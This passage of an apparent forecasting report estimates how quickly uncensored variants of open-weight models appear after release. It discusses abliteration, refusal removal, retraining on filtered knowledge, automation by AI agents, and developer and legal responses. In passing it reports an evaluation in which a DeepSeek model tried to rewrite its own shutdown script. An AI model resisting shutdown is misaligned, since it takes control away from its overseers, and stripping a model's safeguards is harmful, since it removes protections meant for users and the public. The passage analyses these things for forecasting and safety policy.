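The deal has since become less certain. The US Justice Department has asked whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Huang resigned in November. The interim chief executive, Colette Kress, had not commented on the purchase, according to Lee's *With Jensen Huang Gone, Hugging Face's CEO Is Doubling Down*. In early December the purchase was still not complete,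 and Hugging Face's head of product, Jeff Boudier, said nothing would change for users, according to Clubic's *Après l'attaque par des agents IA*. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, so new ownership is unlikely to affect a forecasting question that closes before then.

Hugging Face is still running now that Huang has gone, although a blogger quoted in Qazinform's *Download AI models before it's too late* predicted that it would shut down once he fell. The same article cites a security publication that found no evidence linking the GLM-5.3 removal to Nvidia. Warnings like the blogger's may make later removals less effective by encouraging people to save their own copies.

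Malware is another reason for Hugging Face to check uploads more strictly. A researcher who scanned more than 3 million repositories found malicious code in five uncensored models, according to Gigazine's *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*. One account published the first of its two infected models on November 14, 2026, but the code could not run until the account changed the files on November 26, so a check at upload would have had to recognize dormant code. If Hugging Face held new uploads for even a day of screening, the typical interval for a popular small model could double from the current one or two days.

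### Delayed and withheld weights

When a developer delays publishing the weights, producers have to start later, but they don't necessarily take longer once they have them. Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to users up to 12 days before it planned to publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), and Z.ai's safety review of GLM-5.3 created a similar gap. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it would have no control over how people modified the model after release.

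A developer that delays publishing a model's weights can also decide not to publish them at all. DeepSeek formally allowed for this on December 3, 2026, in a policy that treats its online service and its weights as separate releases. Approval for the service doesn't cover the weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

The policy compares each new model with existing ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes three levels:

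| Level | Capability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the usual safety assessments |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Further risk analysis, safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Committee approval, plus a documented safety margin |

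DeepSeek tests the weights without the filters that protect its online service. ChinaTechNews reports that in an evaluation by the safety organization Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's safeguards and in 12% with them.

The levels are relative, so a model's level can fall even if the model doesn't change. If a competitor publishes a stronger model, DeepSeek could reclassify a withheld L2 model as L1 and release it soon afterwards, so a long delay could end with little warning.

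The policy is voluntary and only days old, so nobody knows how long approval will take or whether the committee will ever reject a release. 刘 also doubts that companies will always keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests. Any models the committee withheld would be missing from the record of past releases, which includes only models with public weights. Suppose DeepSeek withheld one in four of its largest models. The estimated chance of a variant within a week of release, about 70% for famous models of that size, would still apply to the other three. But before DeepSeek had decided whether to publish a given model, the chance that it would be released and then get a variant within a week would be 0.75 × 70%, or about 53%.

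### Removing knowledge instead of adding refusals

Moonshot removed hacking-related data from K3.1 Pro's training, which lowered the model's score on the company's own hacking test by less than ten points, to 81%. That was still far above the 33.3% scored by its predecessor, Kimi K3. Moonshot's figure for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, was 85.7%. Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* reports that Alibaba and Tencent have also released models with reduced hacking ability.

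The most detailed experiment on this approach concerns biology. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material that could help someone make biological weapons. A program searched every document for words on a blocklist and kept documents containing fewer than two of them, about 92% of the main training data. The strict version of the filter dropped all the rest. A milder version sent flagged documents from the last stage of training to a small AI classifier and kept those classified as harmless. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

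The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models withstood up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about the filtered subject, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training withstood. The researchers found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

The 300 million tokens were only about 0.05% of the 550 billion on which each model had trained, so a determined group could retrain a model on far more data than the researchers did. A filtered model could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or found with a search tool. None of the defences in the study withstood an attack that combined retraining with such information.

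Filtering a model's training data probably wouldn't delay the first uncensored variant, because a producer can suppress the model's refusals without supplying the missing facts. A producer could publish an accurately labeled uncensored version within a day, but its answers about the filtered subject would be vague or wrong. *Deep Ignorance* didn't test this directly, because its models were never trained to follow instructions as chatbots usually are.

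A forecaster should therefore separate the time until a variant stops refusing from the time until someone restores knowledge that was filtered out of the training data. The first could stay at a day or two while the second becomes much longer. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) suggests that filtering works better against complex abilities, such as helping with weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. It also points out that coding skill is valuable to both legitimate users and attackers, which gives developers a reason not to remove much of it.

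### Refusals that are harder to remove

Developers could instead try to make the refusals themselves harder to remove, but so far this has worked badly. O'Brien and colleagues cite a series of studies in which several hundred steps of retraining, or fewer, undid existing protections. Bengio and colleagues report that retraining on fewer than 100 examples can also reverse "unlearning" methods, which try to erase knowledge from a finished model.

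The 2026 evidence mostly concerns ordinary models, not ones designed to resist tampering. After Anthropic abliterated GLM-5.3 and its smaller Flash version, their refusal rates fell to 6% and 14% respectively, according to Tom's Hardware. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* found more resistance in some newer models, but nearly all the models in that study had public variants. Greater resistance might therefore lower the quality of variants before it delays them, and a forecasting question that relies on how variants are labeled would miss that change.

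Microsoft's Phi models may be an example of lasting resistance to uncensoring. Their share of uncensored repositories fell from 3.5% to 1.4% after March 2025. Microsoft trains them largely on synthetic text, much of it written by other models, so they may lack material that an uncensored version would need. Producers who got disappointing results may have given up on them.

Phi's share may have fallen for simpler reasons. It would fall by that much if the number of new Phi variants stayed the same while the total number of new variants rose 2.5 times. Qwen and Gemma were attracting more attention in that period, and producers may just have preferred them. Comparing Phi's uncensored variants with its ordinary fine-tunes could help tell these explanations apart. If both fell by a similar proportion, lack of interest would be more likely, and if only the uncensored ones fell, resistance would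 be. Either way, a smaller share is weak evidence about the interval, because the interval depends on a single variant.

### New laws

Neither the United States nor China seems close to a general ban on open-weight models. Axios reported in August 2026 that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate them. Much of the industry opposes broad restrictions. Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and Hugging Face were among those who signed a July letter asking for targeted safeguards instead, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models*.

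Open releases in China have continued, as Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, although observers have been predicting a crackdown since DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025. A tiered system looks more likely than a ban, which is how the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* interprets official signals. Even a modest rule could change how Chinese developers work. Safety-test results had been published for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, according to a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis cited by Actualno. If such tests became compulsory, many releases might come later.

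The effect of a law would depend on whom it covered. Rules for developers would mostly delay or prevent the release of weights, so the interval would start later or not at all. Rules for the people who modify models would be hard to enforce, since many are individuals known only by an account name, and some would be in other countries. Rules for hosts would probably lengthen the interval most. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* argues that open-weight models have no single provider through which governments can enforce a policy. That is true of copies already on private machines, but less so of new variants, nearly all of which first reach a large audience through Hugging Face.

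Laws usually come with more warning than company decisions do. If a question closes within weeks, a forecaster can mostly ignore any rule that isn't already scheduled to take effect before then.

### Larger models

If the largest open-weight models keep growing, fewer people will be able to alter them. An experienced team would need an estimated 600 GPU-hours to abliterate GLM-5.3. If the work grows in proportion to size, a model ten times as large would need 6,000 GPU-hours, or about four days on 64 GPUs. That would still be quick for a well-funded team, but hardly any hobbyists could rent so many GPUs. Better methods could reduce the GPU-hours needed, so 6,000 is closer to an upper estimate than a prediction.

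Large models might also change how people access uncensored versions. A startup called Abliteration AI made its own abliterated version of GLM-5.3 and sells access to it online without publishing the weights, according to famesystems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It*. The article appeared on September 8, 2026, two weeks after GLM-5.3's weights came out. Such services used to be rare. In October 2025, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a site that sells access to many models.

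If more companies sell access to uncensored versions instead of publishing them, the record will become less useful, because a service leaves no repository and doesn't count as a published derivative. The measured interval for very large models could grow even while paying customers get uncensored versions sooner. Smaller models give less reason to expect this, since users can run them at home.

### AI agents that do the modifying

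AI agents could shorten the interval. An agent can watch for a release at any hour, download the model, run an existing tool, check the result and upload it. For a popular small model, this could cut the interval from a day to an hour or two. If a model has a new architecture, an agent might write the missing software support instead of waiting for someone else to do it. Agents can't do much about slow downloads or a shortage of GPUs.

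Agents would probably have the largest effect on models that nobody bothers with now. The interval for OLMo 2 32B was about 20 months, apparently because no one was interested, but an agent instructed to process every new release would include such models anyway. Agents could also keep old tools working. Heretic has had no maintainer since its developer died, and adapting it to new models is the kind of programming that agents already do well.

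This argument rests mostly on what agents can do elsewhere. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* counts accounts, and we can't tell from an account whether a person or an agent ran the tool. Some commercial agents might refuse the job, though a producer could use an open-weight model as the agent instead. The best evidence of automation would be a change in upload patterns. An account that covered 72 model families in a week, including obscure ones, would probably be automated, since the most productive known user of Heretic took 79 days to cover that many.

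### Will the pattern last?

The strongest reason to expect the pattern to last is that one willing person is enough to produce an uncensored version. Neither Hugging Face nor a government can take back the tools that producers already have. The pattern for popular small models also held after Heretic arrived and greatly changed how people do the work. Most of the proposed obstacles would delay the release of weights or limit what a model knows, and neither stops people from removing refusals.

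All the fast cases happened while Hugging Face tolerated uncensored models, so even a long run of them is no evidence of what would happen under a different policy. The company could change its rules suddenly, and every forecast that depended on the site would then be wrong at the same time. Developers could also stop publishing their most capable models, although smaller ones would probably still appear.

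For questions that close within weeks, it is better to assume that past patterns will continue. A small risk of sudden change hardly affects a short forecast but adds up over a long one. If there were a 2% chance each month that Hugging Face would ban uncensored variants, the chance of a ban would be about 0.5% within a week and 22% within a year. If a ban cut the chance of a variant appearing on the site within a week of release from 90% to 30%, the forecast for a popular small model released today would stay at about 90%. For a similar model released a year from now, it would be 0.78 × 90% + 0.22 × 30%, or about 77%. The 2% is only an illustration, and a question that accepted uploads to any public site would need a much smaller reduction.
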